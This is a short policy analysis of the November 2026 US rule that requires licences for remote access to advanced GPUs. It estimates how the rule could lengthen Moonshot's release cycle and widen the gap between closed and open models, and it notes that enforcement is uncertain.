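In November 2026, the United States tried to slow Chinese developers by restricting their computing power. Many had avoided the ban on importing advanced Nvidia chips by renting them in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, November 2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November.

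This weakens the premise that open models will soon catch up. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access completely. A developer's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every year. So even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before, Moonshot would be about three months further behind on average. The lead of closed models over all open ones would grow by less, because other developers would keep releasing open models.

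The rule can't affect models people have already downloaded, and it doesn't slow American open developers. It may also encourage Chinese companies to use their chips more efficiently. The February post on open models cites an argument that earlier export controls had this effect, with DeepSeek's R1 as the main example.

Enforcement is also uncertain. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported in July that an American official had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If the official was right, Moonshot had already got around one set of chip controls, and the new licences will slow it only if the government can find out who is really using the chips.
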